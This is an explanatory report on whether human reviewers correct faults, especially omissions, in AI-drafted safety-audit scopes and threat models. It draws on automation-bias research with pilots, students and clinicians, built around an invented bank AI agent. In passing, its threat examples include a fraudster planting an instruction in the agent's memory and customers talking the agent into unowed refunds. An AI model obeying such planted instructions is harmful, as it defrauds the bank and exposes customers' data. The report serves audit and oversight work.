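# Do human reviewers correct AI-drafted scopes in safety audits?

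## What an audit scope decides and how a draft of one can be wrong

A safety audit of an AI system is a formal review of how the system performs, how the organisation behind it manages risk, or both. The organisation may run the audit itself or bring in outsiders. No audit can cover everything, so someone must first decide its scope, meaning what it will examine. AI models now draft scope documents, including at some AI laboratories, and a person then reads the draft, changes what seems wrong and approves it. That approval is only as reliable as the person's ability to notice faults in the draft, including omissions.

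In an invented example, an online bank runs an AI agent, a program built on a language model that can take actions as well as produce text. The agent answers customers, reads their account records and issues refunds. Before an audit, the bank has a model draft a list of 40 threats. They look sensible. For example, a customer talks the agent into a refund they aren't owed, or an impostor gets it to read out someone else's balance. But the list omits the contractors who read logged conversations and the memory the agent keeps between sessions. Customers type card numbers into the chat, and a contractor can copy them. The memory can carry one customer's details into another customer's conversation, or keep an instruction that a fraudster planted in an earlier session.

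A model can draft several kinds of document for such an audit. The **audit scope** states which parts, uses and dangers of a system the audit will test, and which it will not. The bank's scope might include refunds and account queries in the chat window but exclude the telephone line. A **threat model** lists who or what could cause harm through the system, by which route, and with what result. One entry might describe a thief who uses a stolen password to request a refund to a new card, so that the bank loses the money.

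A **hazard analysis** is a structured search for the ways a system could cause harm, whether or not anyone intends it. *Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA* (Mylius, 2025) describes one method, systems-theoretic process analysis. The analyst starts from the losses people want to avoid and the hazards (states of the system that lead to a loss when conditions are bad enough). The analyst then maps which people and programs give commands to which others, and asks how each command could become unsafe. At the bank, the command "issue the refund" becomes unsafe if the agent issues it twice because the first confirmation arrived late. In this report, an **AI-drafted scope** is any of these documents that a model drafted and a person then approved or changed.

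### From the scope to the claim that a system is safe

Testers write tests for the hazards in the scope, and the findings become the evidence for a claim that the system is safe enough to run. A developer may present that claim as a safety case, a structured argument with evidence that a system is acceptably safe in a particular setting. Getting from a hazard to a test can be almost mechanical. In the method Mylius describes, the analyst rewrites each hazard as a rule against it. "The agent transmits sensitive data to outsiders" becomes "the agent must not transmit sensitive data to outsiders", and a tester can then try to make the agent break the rule. If nobody lists a hazard, there is no rule to test and the audit produces no findings about it.

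Suppose the bank's testers try all 40 threats. Three attacks work, the bank fixes the weaknesses, and a second round of tests finds nothing. The auditor truthfully writes that the bank has resolved all identified threats, but the contractors are still reading the chats, because that threat was never on the list. Somebody could read the test records carefully and notice nothing odd, because a test that nobody wrote doesn't show up as a missing result.

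The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a review with guidance from over 100 experts, says that risks are not necessarily low when testers identify none. It adds that red teams (people who attack a system to find its weaknesses) often miss bugs, particularly when they have little access or few resources. Mylius argues that without a systematic method, nobody can be highly certain that a safety case has missed nothing significant. The safety frameworks that leading AI companies had published by September 2025 mention workshops, internal discussion and expert forecasts, but describe no such method. Mylius's paper advocates one particular method, though, and a systematic search can also miss things.

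Auditors can sometimes revise the scope after testing begins. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Auditing*, want auditors to be free to adjust it as issues emerge. A tester who is trying out refund fraud at the bank might notice that the agent remembers yesterday's attempt, and ask for the memory to be added to the scope. Testing the agent won't lead to the same correction for the contractors, because nothing a tester types will reveal that they exist. Brundage and colleagues call the resulting mistake the abstraction error, in which someone examines one component and draws a conclusion about the whole. They want auditors to examine the organisation, its staff and its decisions as well as the model, and an auditor who did so would come across the contractors.

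A gap also differs from a limit that somebody chose and wrote down. According to *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), as of December 2025 Anthropic committed to roughly annual third-party reviews but confined them to "procedural compliance, not substantive outcomes". The reviews therefore did not assess the level of risk or whether the controls worked. Because that limit is in print, readers can object to it and discount the reviews accordingly. Brundage and colleagues ask every audit report to state its scope and level of assurance, which makes this possible. But whoever writes a scope can only exclude what they have thought of, so the bank's scope does not mention that it leaves out the contractors.

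### Gaps and wrong entries

A **wrong entry** is something in the draft that is false or does not belong there. The bank's draft might warn that a fraudster could get the agent to close an account, when the agent cannot close accounts. A **gap** is something the draft should include but doesn't.

Finding these two faults takes different work. A reviewer who reads the line about closing accounts can ask an engineer whether the agent is able to do that, and strike the line out if it can't. The draft doesn't mention the contractors, so the reviewer has to think of them without a prompt. *From Process to Evidence* (Williams, 2026), a study of New York's rules on AI-assisted court filings, makes the same distinction. A lawyer can look up a fabricated citation, but with a missing authority "nothing in the output points to what is absent", so the lawyer can find it only by redoing the research.

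In two studies, AI reviewers detected added content more reliably than missing content. Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Judging Is Not Enumerating*, planted faults in lists of acceptable answers and had models review them. The models caught surplus items six to seven times as often as missing ones. Fox, Markham and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence*, gave models the transcript of a medical consultation and a note of it, and checked whether the models scored a flawed note lower than the same note without the flaw. On this test, where 0.5 is chance, eight designs of AI reviewer scored between 0.79 and 0.94 when the flaw was added or altered content, and between 0.50 and 0.63 when it was an omission.

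People may not share this weakness, or not to the same degree. In an experiment by Biro and colleagues, cited by Fox and colleagues, doctors reviewed AI-drafted patient messages with planted faults. They caught omissions about as often as objective errors, roughly a quarter to a third of each. Both rates are poor, but the doctors did find some omissions, which counts against Williams's stronger claim that reviewing the output cannot deal with omissions "even in principle". Presumably they knew what such a message should contain and noticed when something was missing. It is unclear how far this applies to threat models. Doctors know the form of a message to a patient, and fairly few facts belong in one, whereas a reviewer may be looking at the first threat model ever written for that kind of agent.

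Some evidence suggests that model-written drafts omit items more often than they include surplus ones. Chen and colleagues examined a deployment of 43,227 scored items and found that omissions outnumbered surplus items ten to one among the errors in model-written answer keys. However, an AI judge did the scoring, and an answer key is much simpler than a threat model. In their controlled experiments, the models mostly wrote their lists without reasoning first. When the researchers let two leading models reason, the shortfall nearly vanished for lists that a fixed rule generates, but no fixed rule generates the threats to a bank.

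### Errors by the reviewer

"Gap" and "wrong entry" describe the draft. Two older terms, from research on cockpits and control rooms, describe what the person does with it. An **omission error** is a person's failure to notice a problem that the machine did not point out. A **commission error** is a person's acceptance of machine output that is wrong. The bank's reviewer commits the first by approving a list without the contractors, and the second by leaving in the line about closing accounts. (Writers on law and medicine often use "omission" for the missing item itself, so the word needs care.)

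**Automation bias** is the tendency to let a machine's output replace one's own search and checking. In aviation and monitoring tasks, it led people to overlook problems the system had not flagged and to act on its bad advice. The formal definition by Mosier and colleagues, quoted in *Michael is better than Mehmet*, a study of hiring, covers both errors. So does the current summary by Bengio and colleagues, which describes people relying too heavily on automated output and discounting information that contradicts it. Studies of AI assistance, including in medical diagnosis, have also found the bias. Its strength seems to vary with the task, the interface and whether people are accountable for the result, and a preference for mental shortcuts strongly predicts it.

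*Bias in the Loop* (Beck, Eckman and colleagues, 2025) reports an online experiment with 2,784 people. Each participant saw ten tables of greenhouse gas emissions from company reports. Each table came with a figure presented as the work of an AI, and participants were asked whether it was correct. Of the errors the researchers had planted, participants caught 82% of the garbled numbers, about 77% of the figures taken from the wrong year or category, and 31% of the errors that required an understanding of the reporting rules to recognize.

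Bengio and colleagues report that participants corrected fewer errors when a correction took extra effort, and when they held favourable views of AI. The first finding is milder than it sounds, because participants who had to supply the right figure also raised fewer false objections, and their overall accuracy did not fall. The second rests on a survey of attitudes that fewer than half of the participants had filled in. A larger limitation is that every screen showed a figure to judge, so the experiment tested how people handle wrong entries but not missing ones. It therefore doesn't measure how often a reviewer would notice that a scope had left out the contractors.

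A missed gap also doesn't prove automation bias. The bank's reviewer might have forgotten the contractors even without a draft. Showing that the draft caused the omission requires a comparison with people who worked without one. *Automation bias in electronic prescribing* reports such a comparison, in which participants missed 28.7% more prescribing errors when the software failed to alert them than they did with no software.

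*Assessing the Impact of Automated Suggestions on Decision Making* (Levy, Agrawal and colleagues, 2021) reports a study closer to the reviewer's situation. In it, 18 clinicians marked medical terms in patients' notes, most of them starting from notes that a machine had partly marked. The typical clinician accepted 17% of the machine's wrong labels. Clinicians with suggestions marked 58% of the terms the machine had missed, while those without suggestions marked 74% of the same terms. The group without suggestions had only three members, so the size of that difference is uncertain. Still, the pattern is worrying for audits, where the obvious way to save time is **draft-first review**, in which the reviewer sees the machine's draft before making any list of their own. The alternative is **independent listing**, in which the person and the machine each make a list without seeing the other's,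 and someone merges the two.

Two measures help distinguish gaps from wrong entries. The **correction rate** is the share of a draft's known faults that reviewers find and fix, calculated separately for each type. **Recall** is the share of the items that should have been found that were found. Suppose four of the bank's 40 threats are wrong entries and two threats are missing. The draft then has 36 of the 38 threats that belong on the list, so its recall is 95%. If a reviewer removes all four wrong entries but adds nothing, the correction rate is 100% for wrong entries and zero for gaps. A combined rate of four out of six, or 67%, would hide the fact that neither gap was fixed. Recall stays at 95%, but it treats every threat as equally serious, and the two missing threats may be the most serious.

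This arithmetic works because the case is invented and the number of gaps is known. Williams notes that lawyers searching a set of documents can calculate their recall because the set is fixed. A generated document has no fixed set to check it against, so reviewers can try to estimate what is missing but can't tell from the draft.

### The reviewer's three questions

Someone who receives the bank's draft has to ask: what is wrong here, what is missing, and how would I know?

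To find the first kind of error, the reviewer compares each entry with the real system. Review procedures tend to be clearest for this check. *ThreatForest* (2026) describes a system of AI agents that draft threats and attack routes, and it includes a step in which a human expert flags false positives. An expert could do this well without considering any threat that is missing from the list.

To answer the second question, the reviewer has to look outside the draft, for example by checking a record of who can open the chat logs or asking the engineers what the agent stores. A polished draft makes this check feel unnecessary. Narayan (2026), who builds threat-modelling software, warned in a talk to security practitioners of an "illusion of completeness" in AI-assisted threat models, which look finished and authoritative but contain hidden errors. The warning comes from practice and isn't backed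 by measurements, though Levy and colleagues saw something similar in the clinicians they studied, who believed they were being thorough while they added fewer terms of their own.

That is also why answering the third question requires some evidence, beyond the reviewer's own confidence, that a search like theirs would have found a gap if there was one.

Knowing that a human approved the draft doesn't answer any of the three questions. Williams reports that under a model rule New York judges may adopt, a signature on an AI-assisted filing certifies that a careful review took place, but that nobody has the error rates that would show what such a review catches. An approval on a threat model has the same defect. The approval on the bank's threat model would carry the same name and date whether or not the reviewer knew the contractors existed.

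## What pilots did with machine-made plans and warnings

In the early 1990s, as airlines installed cockpit computers that could plan routes and diagnose faults, aviation researchers began to study how people check a machine's work. Their closest parallel to a drafted scope is an experiment on flight plans, because a flight plan, like a list of threats, can look finished even when it fails to account for something its reader knows.

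### Routes proposed by a computer

In *Design of a Cooperative Problem-Solving System for En-Route Flight Planning*, Layton, Smith and McCoy (1994) gave 30 airline pilots a desktop planning tool and four flights heading into bad weather. The pilots worked for eight major airlines and averaged 9,300 hours of commercial flying. They thought aloud as they decided what each aircraft should do.

The researchers built three versions of the tool and gave each one to ten pilots. With the sketching version, a pilot clicked out a route point by point on a weather map, and the computer filled in the altitudes, fuel and arrival time. With the on-request version, the pilot could also set limits on turbulence and rain and have the computer search for the shortest route within them. The automatic version had both features and also displayed a suggested route as soon as the flight appeared on the screen.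 Every pilot could see the same weather and sketch any route.

The researchers chose the third flight, from Cheyenne to San Antonio, because they knew the computer would handle it badly. Thunderstorms were scattered over a wide area, and the computer suggested going east, between two severe storms that might merge. It suggested this route because it treated the weather forecast as certain and did not account for storms moving differently, as summer storms in Texas are notorious for doing. The pilots knew enough to notice this omission.

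One of the ten sketching pilots chose the eastern route, as did three of the on-request pilots and four of the automatic group. Even if the tools made no difference, two groups of ten would show a difference as large as one versus four about 30% of the time (by Fisher's exact test). Any case for an effect therefore has to draw on all four flights, and on what the pilots examined as well as what they chose.

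| Flight | Pilots who did this, out of 10 | Sketching | On request | Automatic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Took the computer's route | 2 | 9 | 9 |
| 1 | Worked out routes in more than one direction | 4 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | Went in the computer's direction | 6 | 9 | 10 |
| 2 | Worked out routes in more than one direction | 8 | 5 | 4 |
| 3 | Took the computer's poor route | 1 | 3 | 4 |
| 3 | Worked out routes in more than one direction | 5 | 3 | 9 |
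| 4 | Went in the computer's direction | 5 | 5 | 7 |
| 4 | Worked out routes in more than one direction | 6 | 5 | 9 |

On the first flight, all 30 pilots went north of the storm, but most of the sketching pilots stayed farther away from it than the computer's route did. Layton and colleagues traced the difference to a single point on the map, where a pilot sketching a route had to zoom in and choose the next leg. One option ran close to the forecast storm, and seeing it led pilots to ask what would happen if the storm moved. Of the 20 pilots who could get a route from the computer, 18 looked at the whole route on the national map, thought it was fine and didn't examine that choice.

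The researchers had made the same mistake, even though they had designed the scenario and were studying this effect. Before the experiment they had predicted in general terms that automatic suggestions would make pilots think less about uncertainty, but they hadn't seen that this applied to the first flight. They write that they had unintentionally behaved like the pilots in the automatic group.

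The first flight shows a change in how pilots searched but no harm from it, because none of the northern routes was dangerous. On the third flight, nine of the ten pilots in the automatic group worked out a route in a second direction, more than in either of the other groups, so they can't have accepted the suggestion blindly. But several of them built the better, western route, saw that moderate turbulence was forecast on its last third, and rejected it for that reason alone. They went back to the eastern route without asking whether the storms on either side of it might move. One of these pilots said afterwards that he would prefer to go west.

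For this reason, Layton and colleagues consider "overreliance" too shallow an explanation. These pilots did look for alternatives, but they judged their own ideas more harshly than the one already on the screen. A reviewer of the bank's threat list could do the same. She might think of the contractors who read the chat logs, remember that they have signed confidentiality agreements, and drop the idea. But she could dismiss several of the draft's 40 threats for equally good reasons, and she keeps them because they are already on the list.

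Working without suggestions also had drawbacks. On the second flight, four sketching pilots went south into headwinds, which used about 3% more fuel and took eight minutes longer. Three of the sketching pilots had never opened the wind display. On the third flight, one sketching pilot flew around the entire storm and burned 24% more fuel than the sensible route needed, and another chose the poor eastern route without the computer suggesting it. So people working alone also miss things, though not necessarily the same things as the machine.

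The suggestions had the least effect on the fourth flight, which had few plausible routes, and the groups' choices there did not differ significantly. A threat model is more like the first three flights, because very many things might belong in it.

Layton, McCoy and colleagues (1993) ran an identical experiment with 27 airline dispatchers, the ground staff who help to plan flights. Smith and colleagues (1997) drew on both groups in *Brittleness in the Design of Cooperative Problem-Solving Systems*. They concluded that a computer's suggestion early in a person's own evaluation can influence how they see the situation and judge the alternatives. A poor suggestion can strongly push them towards a poor decision.

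The pilots' results support that, except perhaps for the word "early". The on-request pilots saw no machine route until they asked for one, yet their choices never differed from the automatic group's by more than two pilots on any flight. The sketching pilots, who never saw a machine route, differed more. This suggests that letting a scope reviewer glance at the system before opening the draft may not be enough. The sketching pilots had done the more demanding work of building a whole plan themselves.

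### Missing warnings and false ones

A flight plan is a proposal that a pilot can weigh against others. Cockpit computers also monitor the aircraft and report faults, and pilots can come to rely on these reports instead of checking for themselves.

In *Electronic Checklists*, Mosier, Palmer and Degani (1992) tested this with crews handling a simulated engine emergency. Some crews used a paper checklist and others used an electronic one. One electronic version sensed the aircraft's state and marked items as done. Three quarters of the crews with that version shut down the wrong engine, compared with a quarter of the crews with paper. The researchers concluded that such checklists encourage crews to gather less information and to rely on the checklist instead of checking the state of the aircraft themselves. A scope template filled in by a model can have the same effect, because a reviewer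 who sees "data access reviewed" already ticked has less reason to find out who has access to the data.

In *Automation Bias* (1998), Mosier, Skitka and colleagues put 25 professional pilots through simulated flights in which the automation sometimes failed. Some failures could lead to omission errors. For example, the system might fail to load a new altitude correctly without giving an alert, so only a pilot watching the displays would notice. The pilots missed about 55% of these failures. The study also tested for a commission error by showing a false engine fire message while the other engine indications were normal. Every pilot who received the message shut the engine down, although pilots said in the debriefing that a message alone would not be enough evidence of a fire.

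The result is weaker evidence of carelessness than it first appears, because shutting down an engine that might be burning is cautious, and a pilot with a second engine may reasonably prefer it to waiting. The pilots' later accounts are more troubling. Mosier and colleagues report that pilots tended to "remember" cues they would have expected to see but that had not been there. If document reviewers do the same, a reviewer's sincere account of what she checked is poor evidence that she checked it.

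Neither of these simulator results shows how many of the silent failures the same pilots would have caught without automation. An experiment with students, published by Skitka, Mosier and Burdick in 1999, does compare performance with and without it. Skitka describes the study in *Automation*, a report to NASA. In the experiment, 80 undergraduates flew eight simulated trials of about eight minutes each. They kept a marker on a moving target with a joystick, watched four gauges for readings in the red zone, and pressed a button whenever their aircraft passed certain points on a map.

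Half of the students also had an automated aid that announced events and gave instructions. The researchers told them that the aid could be wrong or silent, but that the gauges and the map were always right. The aid failed to announce six of the 100 events, and on six other occasions it gave an instruction that contradicted the gauges or the map.

Students with the aid missed an average of 2.44 of the six unannounced events (41%), while students without it missed 0.18 (3%). This is good evidence that the aid caused the omissions, because both groups faced the same events on the same gauges. Students with the aid made commission errors even more often, following an average of 3.92 of the six wrong instructions (65%). Nearly a quarter followed all six.

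Even so, the students with the aid did better overall, giving about 89 correct responses out of 100, compared with 84 for those without it. The aid was right most of the time, and it helped them when it was. A bank that compared AI-assisted and unassisted threat models by total threats found might see the same pattern, with the assisted models listing more threats but being more likely to miss any that the AI left out.

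Students who made more errors tended to agree more strongly that the aid had let them offload responsibility. The correlation was 0.44 for omission errors and 0.66 for commission errors. However, they answered the questionnaire after the trials, so some may have been explaining their results after the fact.

Skitka also describes a second experiment, with 144 students, which tried several remedies. Some students worked alone and others in pairs, where the second person helped to watch the screen while doing multiplication problems. Half of them saw the word "Verify" beside every instruction from the aid. In training, some students learned that they could check the aid's instructions, and others learned that they must. The rest learned that people using such aids tend to make omission and commission errors, and how to avoid both.

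Neither the second person nor the word "Verify" significantly affected either kind of error. Teaching students about the errors reduced commission errors but not omissions. Students who were taught made an average of 2.59 commission errors out of six, compared with 3.84 in the group told only that they could check. Across all groups, students missed an average of 1.85 of the six unannounced events.

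This is probably because students can check an instruction they are given but have nothing to check when none is given, which is also why gaps are harder to find than wrong entries. Similarly, a warning about AI mistakes might make a scope's reviewers stricter about the 40 threats on the list without prompting them to look for others. Adding a second signature would not obviously help, at least if both people start from the same draft and the second has other work to do.

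### Attention and experience

Parasuraman and Manzey (2010) reviewed this research in *Complacency and Bias in Human Use of Automation* and proposed that attention explains much of what it found. When people have several things to do at once and a machine seems to be handling one of them, they shift their attention to the others. As long as the machine is right, checking less does no harm, so they learn to check even less. When the machine then fails to report something, nobody is watching. When it gives a wrong instruction, people may not look at the evidence against it, or may look at the right display without taking in what it shows.

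On this account, expertise shouldn't protect much against these errors, because they don't come from laziness or ignorance. Parasuraman and Manzey found that both experts and novices make them. Practice alone does not remove the errors, and training and instructions do not reliably prevent them. Results from the other experiments are mostly consistent with this. Layton and colleagues found no apparent relationship between a pilot's experience and performance. Skitka's training result is a partial exception, but the students who had learned about commission errors still made them on 43% of the opportunities.

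Romeo and Conti (2025), in *Exploring Automation Bias in Human–AI Collaboration*, reviewed 35 studies published between 2015 and April 2025, a period that includes much newer systems. They treat attention as one of several influences on automation bias, along with professional expertise, knowledge of AI and the effort it takes to verify an output. They also warn that explanations can make people more willing to accept a system without making their decisions more accurate, and can strengthen misplaced trust, especially among less experienced professionals who know little about AI.

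The two reviews place different emphasis on experience, but they are compatible, since experts can be vulnerable and novices more so. Romeo and Conti's point about explanations matters more for scope review, because the older experiments could barely test it. The students' aid displayed a short instruction, and the planning tool drew a line on a map. A language model can give a fluent reason for every threat it lists and everything it excludes. Those reasons will probably make sense, and the reviewer may spend her attention checking that they do.

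### From the cockpit to the scope

A reviewer has much more time than a pilot. In the student experiment, a gauge returned to normal after ten seconds, and anyone who hadn't responded by then had missed the event. The bank's reviewer can put the draft aside, make enquiries and return to it the next day. She doesn't have to steer anything while she reads, but she may well have other work, and Parasuraman and Manzey argue that complacency about automation arises when tasks compete for attention.

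But time helps only if the reviewer uses it. Layton's pilots had roughly 20 minutes for each flight in a three-hour session, about half of which was training. They could try as many routes as they liked. On the first flight, most of those who could get a route from the computer stopped after one, apparently because it looked good enough. It isn't clear that a longer deadline would have changed that. Similarly, if the bank gives its reviewer a week and she is satisfied after an hour, the extra time won't improve the audit.

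In the students' trials and in the false engine fire, the correct answer was displayed near the machine's message, and the students knew that their gauges were always accurate. A scope reviewer has a harder task because no instrument shows her that a threat model leaves out the contractors. Access records would reveal them, but she has to think to ask for those records. She also learns less from her mistakes than a pilot, who will usually find out after ignoring a failing engine. If she approves an incomplete scope, she may hear nothing for years, and each audit without a reported problem gives her another reason to trust the drafts.

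The 3% of events missed by unaided students is a poor guide to how well people would do without a draft, because spotting a gauge in the red is much easier than thinking of a threat that nobody has mentioned. An unaided reviewer might miss many such threats. The flight plans are a better comparison, because no instrument showed the pilots that the eastern route was bad. They had to rely on what they knew about storms, and 4 of the 10 who started with the computer's suggestion took that route anyway.

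A pilot can fly only one route, so choosing his own means rejecting the computer's. A reviewer can keep all 40 of the model's threats and add the contractors, which should make it easier to speak up. But the pilots had to compare the original route with at least one other before they could finish, while a reviewer can approve a list without comparing it with anything. Reviewers could therefore correct the computer more or less often than the pilots did.

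## What clinicians did with machine advice and machine-written drafts

Some doctors already do a job much like approving a drafted scope. In several large American health systems, a language model drafts replies to the messages that patients send through the hospital's website, and a doctor edits, sends or ignores each draft. In their 2025 experiment, Biro and colleagues tested how many faults doctors miss in such drafts. The doctors caught omissions about as often as objective errors.

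PcMED Project's *Do Physicians Correctly Identify Errors in AI Generated Responses* summarizes a study in which 20 primary care doctors from 13 clinics in the Baltimore and Washington area each received 18 patient messages with AI-written replies. Four of the replies contained a factual error or a harmful omission, and the researchers checked whether each doctor corrected it before "sending" the reply. Each fault was missed by at least 13 of the 20 doctors. On average, doctors missed two thirds of the faults, and only one doctor corrected all four.

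epocrates, which publishes research briefs for clinicians, reports that 13 to 15 doctors missed each fault, and that doctors sent 35% to 45% of the faulty drafts without changing anything. Since about two thirds of the faults survived, doctors must have edited somewhere between a fifth and a third of the faulty drafts and left the fault in. An edit history is therefore weak evidence of a successful review. If the bank's reviewer rewords six threats and merges two others, the tracked changes prove that she read the list, but she may never have thought about who reads the chat logs.

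In the survey accompanying the experiment, 90% of the doctors agreed that the drafts were trustworthy and 75% that they were safe to use. That wasn't unreasonable, because 14 of the 18 drafts had no planted fault. So even if a reviewer thinks well of a tool's drafts in general, we can't infer much about whether she caught the fault in a particular one.

The study is small, and it compares omissions with errors using only four drafts, so a different choice of faults might have produced a clear difference. No group of doctors wrote replies from scratch, so the experiment can't show whether the drafts caused the misses.

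### Drafts in daily use

Doctors in real clinics seem much more selective. Hu, Guo and colleagues (2025), in *A systematic review of early evidence on generative AI*, reviewed 23 studies of drafted replies. In one hospital project, clinicians used 12% of 21,323 drafts. In another, they used 17.5% at first, and only 2.6% with little or no editing. *Utilization of Generative AI-drafted Responses for Managing Patient-Provider Communication* (2025) drew on the activity logs of 75 professionals at a New York health system, who used 19.4% of drafts. *A scoping review of studies on secure messaging through patient portals* also reports that adoption was low in real-world pilots and that nearly all drafts needed edits.

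These figures don't measure how often clinicians correct drafts, because a clinician who ignores a draft for being long-winded hasn't checked it for faults. Ignoring a draft also takes little effort when the alternative is to type three sentences. The bank's reviewer would have to replace a list of 40 threats, which could take days, so she has a much stronger reason to keep the draft.

Faults may also be rarer at work than in Biro's experiment, where 22% of the drafts had planted faults. In one study that Hu and colleagues reviewed, six radiation oncologists judged that about 7% of drafts posed a risk of severe harm or death. The figures measure different things, because a draft can be wrong without being that dangerous. But if people check less when a machine errs less often, as the attention account of automation bias predicts, doctors may catch a smaller share of faults at work than they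 did in the experiment.

The best result for human review comes from medical notes. *For the record*, a 2026 review of software that turns speech into clinical records, reports that human review reduced clinically significant errors in speech-recognition notes from 63.6% to 7.8%. These errors are probably easier to catch because misheard speech often leaves a word that makes no sense. The paper also warns that omissions may be particularly hard to spot.

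Newer tools listen to a consultation and write a summary, which can omit a fact without any sign that it is missing. Fox and colleagues cite three audits of such notes, in which omissions made up between 54% and 86% of all errors. In their own audit of three products, two recorded physical examinations for consultations held by telephone. A doctor who remembers that the consultation was a phone call can delete the examination at once, but she can notice a missing allergy only if she remembers the allergy itself.

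### What the computer left unmarked

Radiologists have worked with a simpler kind of machine output for much longer. Computer-aided detection software marks places on a breast image that might be cancer. A cancer the software fails to mark is a gap in its output, but unlike the bank's contractors, the cancer is still on the screen for the reader to see.

Patterson and Kunar (2024), in *The message matters*, write that this software helps people find cancers when it is accurate, but that when it fails, people miss more cancers and raise more false alarms. They suggest that marks drawn on the image could make this worse by capturing attention and covering some of the tissue. A threat model with three entries in bold red might similarly capture a reviewer's attention.

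The effect of the software varies by reader. In *Who could benefit the most from using a computer-aided detection system*, 20 readers examined 70 mammograms, some normal and some containing a mass, with and without the software. The 13 residents found 63% of the masses alone and 68% with the software. The seven breast radiologists found 74% alone and 73% with it. The percentages imply that the set contained 15 masses, so the residents found on average less than one more mass each with the software.

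The radiologists' average stayed flat because some improved with the aid and others got worse. Three with ten or more years' experience rose from 69% to 76%, while the other four, who had done better unaided, fell from 78% to 72%. These groups are far too small to establish which readers benefit.

*Dedicated computer-aided detection software for automated 3D breast ultrasound* reports a similar result with eight readers. On average they found 84% of cancers with or without the software, though four readers found more with it and two found fewer. Readers marked a malignant lesion and then classified it as benign 11 times with the software and five times without it. So they looked at more of the right places but didn't always judge them correctly. A reviewer who thinks of the contractors and then dismisses them makes the same kind of mistake.

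### Experience and wrong suggestions

Dratsch and colleagues tested what happens when the machine gives a wrong answer. *Augmentation or erosion*, a critical review of AI and clinical reasoning, describes how 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms on BI-RADS, the standard scale for how suspicious a breast image looks. Each image came with a suggested rating that the radiologists believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to establish the system's credibility, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

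| Radiologists' experience | Rated correctly when the suggestion was right | Rated correctly when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderate | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

The three groups performed almost equally well when the suggestions were right. Experience made a large difference only when the machine was wrong, and even then the most experienced radiologists got fewer than half of the images right. A bank that chose its reviewer based on her work with good drafts would therefore learn very little about how she would handle a bad one.

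The table compares right suggestions with wrong ones. It doesn't include readers who had no suggestion, so some of the drop may be because right suggestions helped. The suggestions were also invented for the experiment, and users would probably eventually stop trusting a tool that was wrong 30% of the time.

A later simulation also suggests that experience helps. *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates* compared people at two levels of radiology training who made decisions about written breast-imaging cases. It found that more advanced training had a very strong protective effect (odds ratio 0.09), but the sample was small and the researchers want larger studies to confirm the result.

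Experience helps in radiology because the radiologist can check the image herself. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a review of AI in medical education, reports that people defer to a machine more as its output becomes harder to verify, and that non-specialists and junior trainees agree more often with wrong output. On the bank's list, an engineer can test in a minute whether the agent can close accounts. It might take a week to establish whether "the agent could be manipulated over many sessions" is a real danger, and a busy reviewer is likely to leave an entry like that unchanged.

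### Faulty advice from language models

*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a randomised trial in Pakistan, run between June and August 2025, with 44 doctors who had completed a 20-hour course on AI. The course covered what language models can do, how to prompt them and how to evaluate their output critically. Each doctor had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-4o as well as the usual reference works. For half of the doctors, the researchers put deliberate errors into the recommendations for three of the six cases.

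Doctors offered error-free recommendations scored 84.9% for diagnostic reasoning, and those offered the flawed set scored 73.3%. After statistical adjustment, the difference was 14 percentage points for diagnostic reasoning and 18 points for the doctor's first-choice diagnosis. Viewing the advice was optional, but about 70% of participants in both groups looked at it, according to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*.

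These averages probably understate the effect of a wrong recommendation, because half of the cases in the flawed set had sound advice. If the two groups did equally well on those, the gap on the altered cases was about twice as large as the average gap. Every doctor in the trial had taken the course, so the trial can't show whether the training helped, only that 20 hours of it was not enough to eliminate the effect. The trial also had no group without AI, so it can't show whether bad advice was worse than no advice.

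*Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* (Cusacovich, Pinilla and Garcia Castro, 2026) compared consultations in which doctors could see an AI assistant's suggested diagnoses with consultations in which they couldn't. Thirteen Spanish family doctors held 260 spoken consultations with simulated patients, whose cases the researchers had chosen for their difficulty. The assistant listened and generated suggestions in every consultation, but displayed them only in some, picked at random.

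By hiding some of the suggestions, the researchers could count how often doctors reached the assistant's wrong answer on their own. When the assistant was wrong, the doctor's first diagnosis matched its suggestion in 55.8% of the consultations where the suggestion was visible and 38.8% of those where it was hidden. The difference could be due to chance (P = 0.09). If both estimates are right, about 70% of the matches that looked like deference would have happened without the doctor seeing the suggestion, because the same misleading symptoms led both the doctor and the assistant to the wrong diagnosis.

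With the assistant, doctors in the study included the correct diagnosis among their three best guesses in 74.6% of consultations overall, compared with 62.3% without it. However, the doctors without the assistant weren't allowed any reference works either, and one of the researchers works for the company that makes the assistant.

### Average benefit and the machine's own mistakes

Doctors can do better on average with a machine while doing worse on the cases it gets wrong. *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (2026) compared the answers 46 doctors gave alone with their answers after help from a language model. Their accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. The doctors corrected 64.3% of their wrong answers when the model was right, but they also changed 35.4% of their right answers to wrong ones when the model was wrong.

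An invented example shows how these rates combine. Suppose a doctor answers 100 questions and gets 70 right alone, while the model gets 90 right and errs at the same rate on questions the doctor finds easy and hard. Suppose also that the doctor never changes an answer the model agrees with, and stays wrong when both are wrong. The study's switching rates then give these results, rounded to whole questions.

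| Questions | Number | Doctor right alone | Doctor right with the model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model is right | 90 | 63 | 80 |
| Model is wrong | 10 | 7 | 5 |
| All | 100 | 70 | 85 |

The doctor gains 15 correct answers overall, but drops from seven right to about five on the ten questions that the model gets wrong. A hospital that cares about the total should buy the model. An auditor who relies on the doctor to catch the model's mistakes should look at those ten questions instead. As models improve, they will get fewer questions wrong, and such questions will matter less to the total, but that alone won't make the doctor any better at them.

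The doctors were much more likely to accept advice that came with a citation. When the advice was wrong, doctors who had been right kept their answer 92% of the time if it had no supporting citation, but only 35% of the time if it had one. Acceptance of correct advice rose from 34% to 77% with a citation. Other differences between the questions may explain part of this. Even so, a threat model in which every entry cites a published incident will probably get an easier review, whether or not the incidents are relevant to the bank.

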